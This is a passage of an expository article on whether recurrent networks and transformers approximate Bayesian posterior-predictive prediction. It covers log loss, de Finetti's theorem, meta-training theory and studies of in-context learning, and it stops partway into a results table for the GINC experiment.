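# Do recurrent networks and transformers approximate Bayesian prediction?

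## Prediction under uncertainty about the task

Bayesian prediction forecasts the next item in a sequence when the process that generates the sequence is unknown. It averages the forecasts of every process that might be at work, weighting each by how plausible that process is given the items so far. Recurrent networks and transformers, the two main families of neural network for sequences, learn to predict next items from examples. Nobody builds this averaging into them, but they may still come close to it. For small networks trained on toy data such as coin flips, researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer and compare it with the network's predictions. They can't do this for large language models, because nobody can write down the right prior, so they rely on other kinds of evidence.

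### Sequence models

A sequence model maps a prefix (the items seen so far) to a probability distribution over the next item. For a coin, the output is a single number, the probability of heads. For a language model, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each item in a sequence, given the items before it, gives the probability of the whole sequence. The model's next-item predictions for all prefixes therefore determine a distribution over complete sequences.

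A recurrent network reads one item at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, write one step as

$$(p_t, m_t) = f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1}),$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the latest item, $m_{t-1}$ the old memory, $m_t$ the new memory and $p_t$ the prediction. After the step the item itself is gone, and anything about it that matters later has to be in $m_t$.

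A transformer keeps the whole prefix. For every item it stores two vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. At each new position it computes a query $q$, compares the query with all the stored keys, and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$\frac{\sum_i \exp(q^\top k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_i \exp(q^\top k_i)}.$$

This operation is attention. *Hybrid Associative Memories* (Lufkin, Figliolia and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of attention and recurrent memory. A transformer's memory grows with every item, and the computation needed to compare each item with all earlier ones grows with the square of the sequence length. A recurrent network's memory stays the same size, but the items compressed into it interfere with one another. In simple linear recurrent layers, retrieval degrades quickly once the sequence is longer than roughly the dimension of the key vectors.

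For some tasks, a compressed memory keeps everything needed for prediction. Predicting a coin's next flip requires only the number of heads and tails so far, so heads-tails and tails-heads can lead to the same memory state. These counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they keep all the information in the data about the hidden task. But the counts grow without limit, so a recurrent network with finite memory can track them exactly only up to some sequence length.

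Current open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 combine the two designs, using both attention and a fixed-size recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let such models read a context, erased either the attention memory or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. With only the attention memory, the models looked up specific items at 64–98% of their full accuracy but almost never followed an instruction to answer in a given language. With only the recurrent state, their lookup accuracy fell to zero, but they followed the language instruction at 70–80% of their full accuracy.

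### Measuring predictions in bits

Log loss is the usual score for a probabilistic prediction. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and infinite if it was zero.

To compare two predictive distributions $P$ and $Q$, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

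$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is the average extra log loss from predicting with $Q$ when the outcomes really follow $P$. It is zero only when the two distributions agree.

### The posterior predictive

Suppose that a hidden parameter or rule $\theta$ generated the sequence. This is the latent task: the bias of the coin, say, or the function that links questions to answers in a prompt. A prior $\pi(\theta)$ gives the probability of each task before any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that each task would have produced the observed items, and rescales so that the total is one. The result is the posterior, $\pi(\theta \mid x_{1:n})$. The posterior predictive is then the average

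$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int \pi(\theta \mid x_{1:n})\; p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta, x_{1:n})\; d\theta.$$

The integral averages the forecasts one would make if one knew the task, weighted by the posterior. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, contrast this with the other standard procedure, which estimates $\theta$ from the data and then predicts as if the estimate were correct. The Bayesian average accounts for the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$.

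Suppose four flips of a coin have come up heads, heads, heads, tails. The probability that the next flip is heads depends heavily on the prior over the coin's bias.

We start with a uniform prior, under which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability of a particular sequence with $h$ heads and $t$ tails is $\int_0^1 \theta^h(1-\theta)^t\,d\theta = h!\,t!/(h+t+1)!$. The four flips have probability $3!\,1!/5! = 1/20$, and the same flips followed by another head have probability $4!\,1!/6! = 1/30$. The predicted probability of another head is the second divided by the first, $20/30 = 4/6$. In general it is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$.

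Suppose instead that the coin has bias 0.2 or 0.8, each with probability one half. The four flips have probability $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.1024$ if the bias is 0.8 and $0.2^3 \times 0.8 = 0.0064$ if it is 0.2. The ratio is 16 to 1, so the posterior puts 16/17 on a bias of 0.8 and 1/17 on a bias of 0.2. The prediction is $\tfrac{16}{17}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{17}\times 0.2 = 13/17$.

Someone who ignores priors and reports the raw frequency of heads would answer 3/4.

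| Predictor | Heads after one head | Heads after three heads and a tail | Log loss if heads follows | Log loss if tails follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 2/3 | 4/6 ≈ 0.667 | 0.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Prior split between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.68 | 13/17 ≈ 0.765 | 0.39 bits | 2.09 bits |
| Raw frequency | 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.42 bits | 2.00 bits |

The raw frequency after four flips lies between the two Bayesian answers. It would even be the exact Bayesian answer for somebody certain from the start that the bias is 3/4. Some prior will produce almost any single prediction, so calling a prediction "Bayesian" means nothing until one names the prior. (Raw frequency gives itself away earlier: after a single head it rules out tails altogether, and the first tail then costs infinite log loss.)

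For this reason, experiments need a Bayesian reference, which is the exact posterior predictive for a stated prior, computed separately from the network. The gap to Bayes is the network's expected log loss minus the reference's on the same sequences. If the reference gives 13/17 and a network gives 2/3, the KL divergence at that prefix is about 0.033 bits. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) used these two priors to measure how much a correct prior reduces log loss. On coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the Bayesian predictor with the two-point prior had a total log loss 2.29 bits lower than the one with the uniform prior over 256 predictions, or less than 0.01 bits per flip. Both predictors converge on the true bias as the flips accumulate, so testing which prior a network follows requires close measurement at short prefixes.

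### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The calculations above used only the counts of heads and tails. A sequence is exchangeable when its probability does not depend on the order of its items. Under the uniform prior, each of the four ways to arrange three heads and a tail has probability 1/20. These flips are exchangeable but not independent, since the probability of heads is 1/2 on the first flip and 2/3 after one head. They are dependent because each flip gives information about the others when the bias is unknown. As Fortini and Petrone explain, there is no physical link between the flips.

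A theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gives the converse. The probabilities of any infinite exchangeable sequence are exactly those of a process that draws a distribution at random from a unique prior and then draws every item independently from that distribution. Someone who specifies only predictions has therefore implicitly chosen a latent task and a prior, provided the predictions make the sequence exchangeable. The theorem does not hold for all finite sequences. If two cards, one marked heads and one marked tails, are shuffled and dealt, both orders are equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, but no mixture of coins gives zero probability to both heads-heads and tails-tails.

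Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that predictions of coin flips must meet to be Bayesian under a single prior over coins. First, each prediction may depend on how many times each outcome has appeared, but not on the order. Second, after any prefix, the predicted probability of heads-then-tails must equal that of tails-then-heads. For items in general, the same must hold for any pair of outcomes. A predictor can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, suppose it gives probability 0.7 to whichever face is ahead, and 1/2 when they are level. It uses only the counts, but it gives heads-heads-tails probability $0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.105$ and heads-tails-heads probability $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.075$. No prior over coins yields both numbers, because any such prior gives the two sequences equal probability. Yet each of the predictions, taken alone, would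 be correct under some prior.

Much sequential data, especially ordinary text, is not exchangeable. The posterior predictive is still well defined for such data, because each latent task can make the next item depend on earlier ones. A similar theorem covers some of these cases, including Markov chains, in which the next item depends only on the current one. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses a version for Markov chains that replaces counts of items with counts of transitions between items.

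### Training on many tasks

Meta-training exposes one network to sequences from many latent tasks. In the training loop Ortega and colleagues describe, each sequence starts with a task drawn from the prior, such as a coin bias, which is hidden from the network. The loop resets the network's memory and generates a sequence from the task. The network predicts each item before receiving it, and the loop adds up the log losses. After a batch of sequences, it adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, then repeats with new tasks. The loss depends on the flips and never directly on the bias, so a network can lower it only by using early flips to predict later ones. The next section proves that the posterior predictive for the training prior has the lowest expected loss.

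After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network can still adapt to a new coin because its predictions depend on the prefix. Adapting to a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) defines it the same way for language models, where the prompt contains a dataset and the model predicts the next data point. The claim that networks approximate Bayes is about this adaptation. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes explicitly, the claim does not imply that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights, is itself Bayesian updating over weights.

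The arrangement also changes when most of the computation happens. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes such inference as amortised, meaning that the heavy computation of simulation and training is done once, in advance, and each later analysis needs only a quick run of the trained network. This saves nothing for a coin, since the formula is a single division. But in one of the harder problems that Feder and Urbanke study, each of 16 symbols stands for a hidden pair of values, and the table that links symbols to pairs changes with every sequence. The exact Bayesian calculation sums over 259,459,200 possible tables, while a trained transformer predicts in a single pass.

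### Three meanings of "approximates Bayes"

People who say that a network approximates Bayesian prediction can have any of these claims in mind:

- (a) Its outputs match the posterior predictive for a stated prior on typical data, meaning sequences drawn in the same way as the training sequences.
- (b) All its predictions together, across every prefix, fit one prior and the posteriors that follow from it.
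- (c) The network internally represents a posterior over latent tasks, updates it as items arrive, and uses it to predict.

Evidence for (a) usually comes as a small gap to Bayes. That gap is an average, and rare prefixes hardly affect it, so a network can have a tiny gap and still make predictions on unusual prefixes that are inconsistent with any single prior. Conversely, the uniform-prior predictor is self-consistent and satisfies (b), but on coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8 it misses the Bayesian reference by those 2.29 bits. For independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution, Falck and colleagues show that (b) holds exactly when the model's predictions make the sequence exchangeable. One consequence is the martingale property, which can be tested without knowing the prior. It requires that predictions not drift on average when a model adds data it has generated itself.

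Claim (c) is about mechanism, so outputs alone cannot settle it. A program that counts heads and tails and returns $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$ matches the uniform-prior reference exactly without representing a distribution over biases. Feder and Urbanke find close agreement in loss but, for this reason, decline to infer posterior computation from it. Aswadi and colleagues stress that different posteriors can also give the same predictions. After three heads and a tail, the uniform prior leaves a broad posterior with mean 2/3, which gives the same forecast for the next flip as certainty that the bias is 2/3. The forecasts differ only over more than one flip. The chance of two more heads is $\tfrac{4}{6}\times\tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.476$ under the broad posterior and $\tfrac{4}{9} \approx 0.444$ under certainty.

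A network with a good internal posterior can still produce poor outputs if it uses the posterior badly. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, found this in pretrained language models fine-tuned to recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. They estimated the models' beliefs about those preferences with linear probes, which are simple readouts fitted to a network's internal activity. In the model fine-tuned on users' true choices, the probes recovered more information about the preferences than the model used in its recommendations. A model fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant made choices much closer to those that would maximize expected utility given its beliefs.

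### The main views

Ortega and colleagues hold that meta-training with log loss pushes any sufficiently capable network towards the posterior predictive, whatever its architecture. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues extended the Bayesian account to language models in 2022. In their account, text comes from many hidden concepts, and the model uses the prompt to infer which concept applies. Their theorem covers an idealised predictor trained on a particular kind of artificial data, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* cautions against reading it as a result about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

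Other researchers think that transformers run a different learning procedure on the examples in the prompt. Candidates include a form of gradient descent within the forward pass and induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Still others work within the Bayesian framework but doubt that the network follows the prior of its training data, especially when that data contained a limited number of distinct tasks. Falck and colleagues reject the Bayesian account for large language models because the predictions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old, violated the martingale property in some of their experiments.

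## The argument that training on many tasks yields a Bayesian predictor

Among all predictors that see the same items, the posterior predictive for the training prior has the lowest expected log loss. Any other predictor's excess loss measures how far its predictions are from the posterior predictive. The theoretical argument, including Ortega and colleagues' case for meta-training, rests on this result.

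### The log-loss identity

Because meta-training hides the task $\theta$ from the network, the training sequences amount to draws from a single distribution, the mixture

$$p(x_{1:N}) = \int \pi(\theta)\,p(x_{1:N}\mid\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The mixture also fixes the probability of each next item. Divide its probability for a prefix and one further item by its probability for the prefix alone:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \int \frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(x_{1:n}\mid\theta)}{p(x_{1:n})}\;p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta,x_{1:n})\,d\theta.$$

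By Bayes' rule the fraction is the posterior over tasks, so the whole expression is the posterior predictive.

Now fix one prefix. Write $p(x)$ for the posterior predictive after it and $q(x)$ for the network's prediction. Across all the training sequences that begin this way, the next item follows $p$. The network's expected log loss is therefore

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

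The right-hand side comes from adding and subtracting $\sum p\log_2 p$ on the left. Its first sum is the loss of the posterior predictive, which training can't change. Its second sum is the KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$, which can't be negative because $\ln y \le y-1$, with equality only at $y=1$. Setting $y=q/p$ gives $\sum p\ln(q/p)\le\sum(q-p)\le 0$, and the leftmost sum is $-D(p\,\|\,q)\ln 2$.

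Averaging over prefixes and adding up the positions gives the identity for whole sequences:

$$\text{loss}(q) = \text{loss}(p) + \sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:n}\sim p}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{1:n})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{1:n})\big)\Big].$$

The sum of divergences is the gap between the network and the Bayesian predictor. It is zero only if the network's predictions match the posterior predictive distribution after every prefix that can occur in training.

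A small gap also limits the error in the prediction. For coin flips, Pinsker's inequality implies that if the divergence at some prefix is 0.01 bits, the network's probability is within 0.06 of the Bayesian one.

The result is old and elementary, but *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) includes a proof because popular machine-learning textbooks leave it out. Similar results hold for other losses. Under squared error, the best predictor is the posterior mean. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the expected error into the squared distance from that mean and the posterior variance, which no predictor can avoid.

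### Why the network needs no task labels

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of the previous section's coins, with bias 0.2 or 0.8 at even odds. Among 10,000 sequences, about 5,000 come from each coin. About 512 of those from the 0.8 coin begin heads, heads, heads, tails, compared with about 32 of those from the 0.2 coin. This prefix therefore appears about 544 times, and the next flip is heads in about $0.8\times512+0.2\times32=416$ of them. Log loss pushes the network's predicted probability of heads after this prefix towards $416/544=13/17$, which is the Bayesian prediction.

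Sequences that a task is unlikely to produce are rare in that task's training data. Among training sequences that share the same past, each task therefore appears in proportion to its posterior probability, as given by Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered" because, given the past, the next item behaves on average like a draw from the posterior predictive. Training thus turns an inference problem into a regression problem, and nobody has to compute a posterior.

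Ortega and colleagues add that the designer need not set up the separate tasks deliberately. Suppose a network with finitely many memory states reads an endless stream from a deterministic source that also has finitely many states. At least one memory state must then recur infinitely often. The stretches between its recurrences act as separate training sequences, and the source's state at the start of each stretch acts as the latent task. However, the designer cannot easily control which tasks the network learns to adapt to, and Ortega and colleagues consider this an open safety problem.

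### A state machine that keeps counts

Ortega and colleagues describe the ideal solution for a recurrent network as a state machine. Each memory state represents everything in the past that matters for prediction, each new item moves the machine to another state, and each state has a forecast. For coin flips, each state is a pair of counts, one for heads and one for tails, and the states form a triangular lattice.

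Merging histories that have the same counts of heads and tails reduces the 2,047 possible histories of at most ten flips to 66 cases. When a class of tasks has no such symmetry, the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with sequence length.

To see whether training produces such a machine, Ortega and colleagues trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) network with 20 cells on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that help it hold information over many steps. They plotted the trained network's memory states along the two directions in which those states varied most, and the plot closely resembled the lattice of counts.

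This is one small example, judged by eye. The theory also guarantees less than the picture suggests. A memory that produces the right forecasts must keep a sufficient statistic, but log loss doesn't penalize keeping extra information. Trained networks often have several distinct states where one would be enough, and training from different random starting weights can produce different machines.

### Where the idea came from

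Researchers were training recurrent networks to act as learning algorithms before the Bayesian account of this training appeared. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) fed a network a series of examples of an unknown function. At each step, the network received a new argument and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the function's value at the new argument. The answers came one step late so that the network couldn't simply copy them. After training, its error jumped whenever a new function began and fell again within a few examples. One LSTM could approximate a new quadratic function of two variables after 35 examples.

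They chose an LSTM because its memory preserves early information better than simpler designs do. The order of the examples carries no information about the function, so an early example should influence the last answer as much as a late one. The LSTM succeeded on a set of 14 Boolean functions, while two simpler designs, an Elman network and a fully recurrent network, failed.

Hochreiter and colleagues gave the "Bayes view" one short paragraph, which describes meta-learning as shifting the learning algorithm's prior to suit the problem domain. They did not identify the optimum, but because they trained with squared error, it is the posterior mean of the function's value, by the analysis above.

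The word "amortised" came from work on probabilistic models. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used it for inference in Bayesian networks, which are graphs of dependent random variables. Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, started from a program that describes how data arise and trained a neural network to infer the program's hidden values from its output. Their network proposed candidate values, which a conventional sampling method then reweighted. Ortega and colleagues take the term from similar work by Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman (2016), *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*. The network Ortega and colleagues describe outputs the forecast directly rather than the hidden values, and no later step corrects it.

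### The conditions, and what fails without them

The identity describes the best possible predictor. Four further conditions must hold before a trained network will behave like it.

First, some setting of the weights must produce the posterior predictive. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no model without memory can do this, however flexible it is, if the tasks differ in their average behaviour. On the two coins, such a model can do no better than predict 1/2 on every flip. Its average log loss is one bit per flip, compared with 0.72 bits for a predictor that has identified the coin. The theorem also applies to models that see only a fixed number of recent items, although a longer window should bring them closer to the posterior predictive. If no setting of the weights produces the posterior predictive, training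 still pushes the network towards the smallest gap it can reach, but the resulting predictor need not be Bayesian under any prior.

Even if suitable weights exist, gradient descent may not find them. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the minimum. The failures of the simpler networks in 2001 seem to be an example, because a large enough recurrent network can in principle run any algorithm. But those networks had at most 20 hidden units and may just have been too small. The identity is still useful when training stops short of the minimum, because it converts the remaining excess loss into an average distance from the Bayesian predictions.

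The third requirement is plentiful data, because the identity concerns expected loss but training minimises the loss on a finite sample. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that a network minimises the sample loss by reproducing the frequencies of the training sequences, if it can represent them. With a million sequences of 100 flips, almost every sequence is unique after a few dozen flips. A perfect memoriser would predict every remaining flip with certainty, and would have infinite loss on a new sequence. Generating fresh sequences for every batch avoids this. Fresh sequences do not help if they all come from a small set of tasks, because the training prior then covers only those tasks (discussed in a later section).

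Wakayama and Suzuki put numbers on the need for data. They study a simplified transformer that weights all its examples equally, trained on $N$ sequences of $p$ examples each. Up to constants and logarithms, they bound its expected squared distance from the Bayesian predictor by

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network computes from each example, $d$ is the dimension of an example and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the data. More features make the Bayesian predictor easier to represent but harder to learn from a given amount of data. The $1/N$ term does not shrink with $p$, so within this bound longer sequences cannot make up for a shortage of tasks.

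They also trained a standard GPT-2 transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions and measured the gap for various $N$ and $p$. A curve of the form the theorem suggests explained 91% of the variation, while curves in $N$ alone or $p$ alone explained at most 3%. They take this as support for the joint dependence on $N$ and $p$ but do not claim that the exponents are exact.

Finally, the test prefix has to be likely under the training distribution, because the identity weights each divergence by the probability of its prefix. For example, the two coins produce ten heads and ten tails, in any order, in the first 20 flips of about one sequence in 500. By symmetry, the Bayesian prediction after such a start is 1/2. A network that predicted 0.9 would be badly wrong, but the mistake would add only 0.0015 bits to its expected loss, so training would do little to correct it. For prefixes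 that never occur in training, including all those longer than the training sequences, the identity does not constrain the network's predictions, which depend on how the network generalises.

Wakayama and Suzuki consider the case where the functions do not change but their arguments come from a new distribution. They show that if the network and the Bayesian predictor both respond smoothly to their inputs, the gap between them can grow by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions of prompts. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the network responds smoothly.

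A separate problem is that a network can match the Bayesian predictor perfectly and still predict poorly when the test task is outside the prior, because the Bayesian predictor itself does badly there. For example, suppose a Bayesian predictor that allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 observes a fair coin. As the flips accumulate, its posterior puts nearly all its weight on one wrong bias or the other most of the time, and its average loss approaches 1.32 bits per flip. Always predicting 1/2 would give a loss of one bit per flip.

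### Learning the task distribution and inferring the current task

A network trained on many tasks must learn during training what the tasks have in common, then infer from each new sequence which task produced it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) separates the prediction error that arises from each kind of learning.

They consider $M$ documents of $T$ tokens. Document $m$ has its own latent task $\theta_m$, and a shared parameter $\psi$ describes the distribution from which the tasks come. An ideal Bayesian reads the whole corpus in order, knowing neither $\psi$ nor any $\theta_m$, and predicts every token before seeing it. Its average loss per token is exactly

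$$\underbrace{\frac{H(\text{corpus}\mid\theta_{1:M})}{MT}}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\frac{I(\text{corpus};\psi)}{MT}}_{\text{learning the task distribution}} + \underbrace{\frac{I(D_m;\theta_m\mid\psi)}{T}}_{\text{inferring the current task}}.$$

Here $H$ is the loss that remains even when every task is known, $D_m$ is a single document, and $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The extra loss from having to learn $\psi$ is spread over all $MT$ tokens, so the amount per token shrinks as the corpus grows. Having to infer the task adds loss in every document, because other documents provide no further information about that task once $\psi$ is known.

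In the coin example, the predictor is given the two-point prior, so it has no task distribution to learn. Over 256 flips, the irreducible loss is about 185 bits, and not knowing which coin is being flipped adds at most one bit in total. In general, having to infer which of $N$ equally likely tasks generated a sequence adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits to the loss on that sequence. For 1,024 tasks, that is ten bits, or 0.1 bits per token over 100 tokens. The bound follows from the mixture formula, which gives any sequence at least $1/N$ of the probability that the true task gives it.

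Jeon and colleagues use this to explain why a few examples can be enough. In their main example, each document comes from one of $N$ transformers with unknown weights. Learning the weights takes a lot of data, but that data can come from the whole corpus. The predictor then only has to infer which transformer produced a new document.

If the learner starts from the wrong prior over $\psi$, the extra loss over the whole corpus is at most the KL divergence of that prior from the correct one. The extra loss per token therefore goes to zero as the corpus grows, provided the wrong prior does not rule out anything the correct one allows.

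These results describe an ideal learner that updates on its training corpus by Bayes' rule. For a network trained by gradient descent, Jeon and colleagues add a divergence term, again using the log-loss identity. The gap between the network's predictions and the Bayesian ones then replaces the extra loss from learning the task distribution. This gap depends on architecture, data and optimisation, and the formula above does not predict its size.

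A network with a small gap from the Bayesian predictor also has the extra error that comes from having to infer the current task. In Wakayama and Suzuki's experiment, the well-trained transformer followed the Bayesian predictor closely. After a few examples, the transformer's error was near that of a Bayesian predictor that was told at the start whether the function was linear.

### Is the result trivial?

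An obvious objection is that calling a trained network Bayesian means only that it fits its training distribution. Every distribution over sequences has conditional probabilities, and minimising log loss pushes any predictor towards them. The proof would hold unchanged without the latent task $\theta$. Any distribution is also trivially a mixture, with a prior that puts all its weight on a single "task", the distribution itself.

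This is correct about the identity. The theorem is a fact about log loss and implies nothing specific about neural networks. But once an experimenter specifies the tasks and the prior, the Bayesian predictor gives definite numbers, and a real network's predictions may differ from them.

Feder and Urbanke make this point by treating the Bayesian predictor as a "falsifiable reference". In the problem with 16 symbols and a hidden table of pairs, they measured how much each predictor's loss exceeded that of a predictor that knows the source exactly. After 1,024 tokens, the excess was 0.038 bits for the Bayesian predictor, but 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs of a two-layer transformer. Both runs did slightly worse than a simpler Bayesian predictor that ignores the pair structure, which had an excess of 0.124 bits. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits. The log-loss identity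 applies equally to both sizes of network, so only the comparison with a named prior showed that the smaller one had failed to exploit the pair structure.

Tests outside the training distribution give a stronger answer to the objection, because fitting the training distribution does not determine how a model predicts there. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on an alphabet of 64 symbols. A fixed table assigned each symbol a pair of values, and each value followed its own Markov chain. At test time they scrambled the labels. A Bayesian predictor that still uses the original table can fit only two separate chains, so its excess loss should level off at a positive value however long the sequence is. In one setting they calculated a limit of 2.24 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens the Bayesian predictor's excess loss was 2.30 bits per token and the transformer's was 2.31, so the transformer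 had reproduced the Bayesian predictor's error.

In another test they replaced one or both chains partway through a sequence. The Bayesian calculation implies that replacing both adds twice as much loss as replacing one. It predicted an extra loss of 0.345 bits, and the measured value was 0.350. This is weaker evidence for Bayesian prediction in particular because, as they note, any predictor that treats the two chains separately and symmetrically shows the same doubling.

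In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers on flips of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly, and asked which other predictors a prompt could turn them into. If the network is Bayesian, a prompt of flips can only update its uniform prior, and the posterior always has a single peak. The Bayesian account therefore predicts that a prompt can adapt the network to one coin of bias 0.2, but that no string of flips can make it optimal for an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8.

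After one head, the optimal predictor for that mixture gives heads a probability of 0.68 on the next flip, while the uniform-prior predictor gives 2/3. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails only makes the uniform-prior predictor change its prediction less after each flip.

The experimental results agreed with the Bayesian argument. The experiments also included "soft" prompts, which are freely tuned vectors that correspond to no actual flips, so the argument doesn't cover them. These prompts worked for the single coin but still fell short for the mixture, where retraining the weights could succeed.

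This defence works only when somebody can write down the prior, so it is not available for language models. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues infer from the theory that these models will approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but note that limited data, limited expressivity, imperfect optimisation and unusual inputs might prevent this. Unless the tasks are specified, that inference is open to the triviality objection, because a better language model is by definition one that fits its text more closely. Feder and Urbanke go further and argue that if the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, there is no Bayesian predictor for the network to approximate. A more specific Bayesian account of language models would need a hypothesis about what the latent tasks behind ordinary text are.

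## The argument that language models infer a hidden concept from the prompt

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that ordinary text has latent tasks behind it. A document usually keeps to one subject and one format, so its early sentences help predict its later ones. They call whatever stays fixed through a document its concept. If every document has a concept, a large body of text already consists of sequences from many latent tasks, as in meta-training. A model that predicts such text well has to infer each document's concept, and a prompt full of examples may trigger the same inference.

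The main illustration of this argument is a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, gave the highest probability to "Polish". The hidden concept is the typical order of a short biography, which gives the name, then the nationality, then the occupation. On this account, the model learned Curie's nationality in pretraining, its initial training on general text, and uses the examples only to identify which pattern to continue.

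### Why an unnatural prompt can still identify the concept

Xie and colleagues make the idea precise with hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and each state emits a token. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, and the concept $\theta$ sets them. To produce a document, one draws a concept from a prior and runs its hidden Markov model to the end. A language model that fits this mixture exactly predicts what follows a prompt using the posterior predictive distribution, where the concepts are the latent tasks.

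Prompts don't look like the documents a model is trained on. A prompt that lists people and their nationalities may have "Mahatma Gandhi" right after "German", but in a biography "German" may be followed by "physicist" and hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi". The standard theorems on how a posterior concentrates therefore don't directly apply, because they assume that the data come from the distribution the model describes.

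In the theorem's setting, a prompt has $n$ independent examples, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Each example has $k$ tokens, the last of which is the answer. The same concept, $\theta^*$, generates the tokens within every example as it would in a document, so only the transitions between examples differ from those in a document.

Consider a rival concept $\theta$. The prompt multiplies the rival's odds against $\theta^*$ by

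$$\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}=\exp\big(n\,r_n(\theta)\big),$$

where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. The tokens inside each example favour $\theta^*$ on average. The jumps may favour the rival, but only by a limited amount, because Xie and colleagues assume bounds on the relevant transition probabilities. They call $\theta^*$ distinguishable if, for every rival,

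$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average divergence between the true distribution of an example's $j$-th token and the rival's prediction for it. The two error terms bound the distortion from the delimiter and from the unnatural start of each example. Suppose the tokens in each example provide five bits of evidence for the right concept and the distortions remove at most three. Each example then adds at least two bits on average, so ten examples favour the right concept by about a million to one.

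If the condition holds, the model's top answer converges to the best answer under $\theta^*$ as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding jumps. Other concepts that fail the condition must make predictions close to those of $\theta^*$, and under further assumptions the extra error they cause falls roughly as $1/k$.

The theorem describes the Bayesian predictor and assumes that the language model equals it. It also assumes that the prompt's concept occurred in pretraining.

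### The GINC experiment

To test whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial language called GINC. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, much as a biography pairs Einstein with nationality. The language has five concepts, which share a table that gives the token for each pair and differ only in how likely each property is to follow another. The entity stays the same at each step with probability at least 0.9, because real text tends to stay with one person for a while. The training set had 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens, each generated from a single concept.

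Xie and colleagues trained transformers of the GPT-2 design and LSTMs on these documents, then tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples of three to ten tokens. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, the results were:

| Network | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
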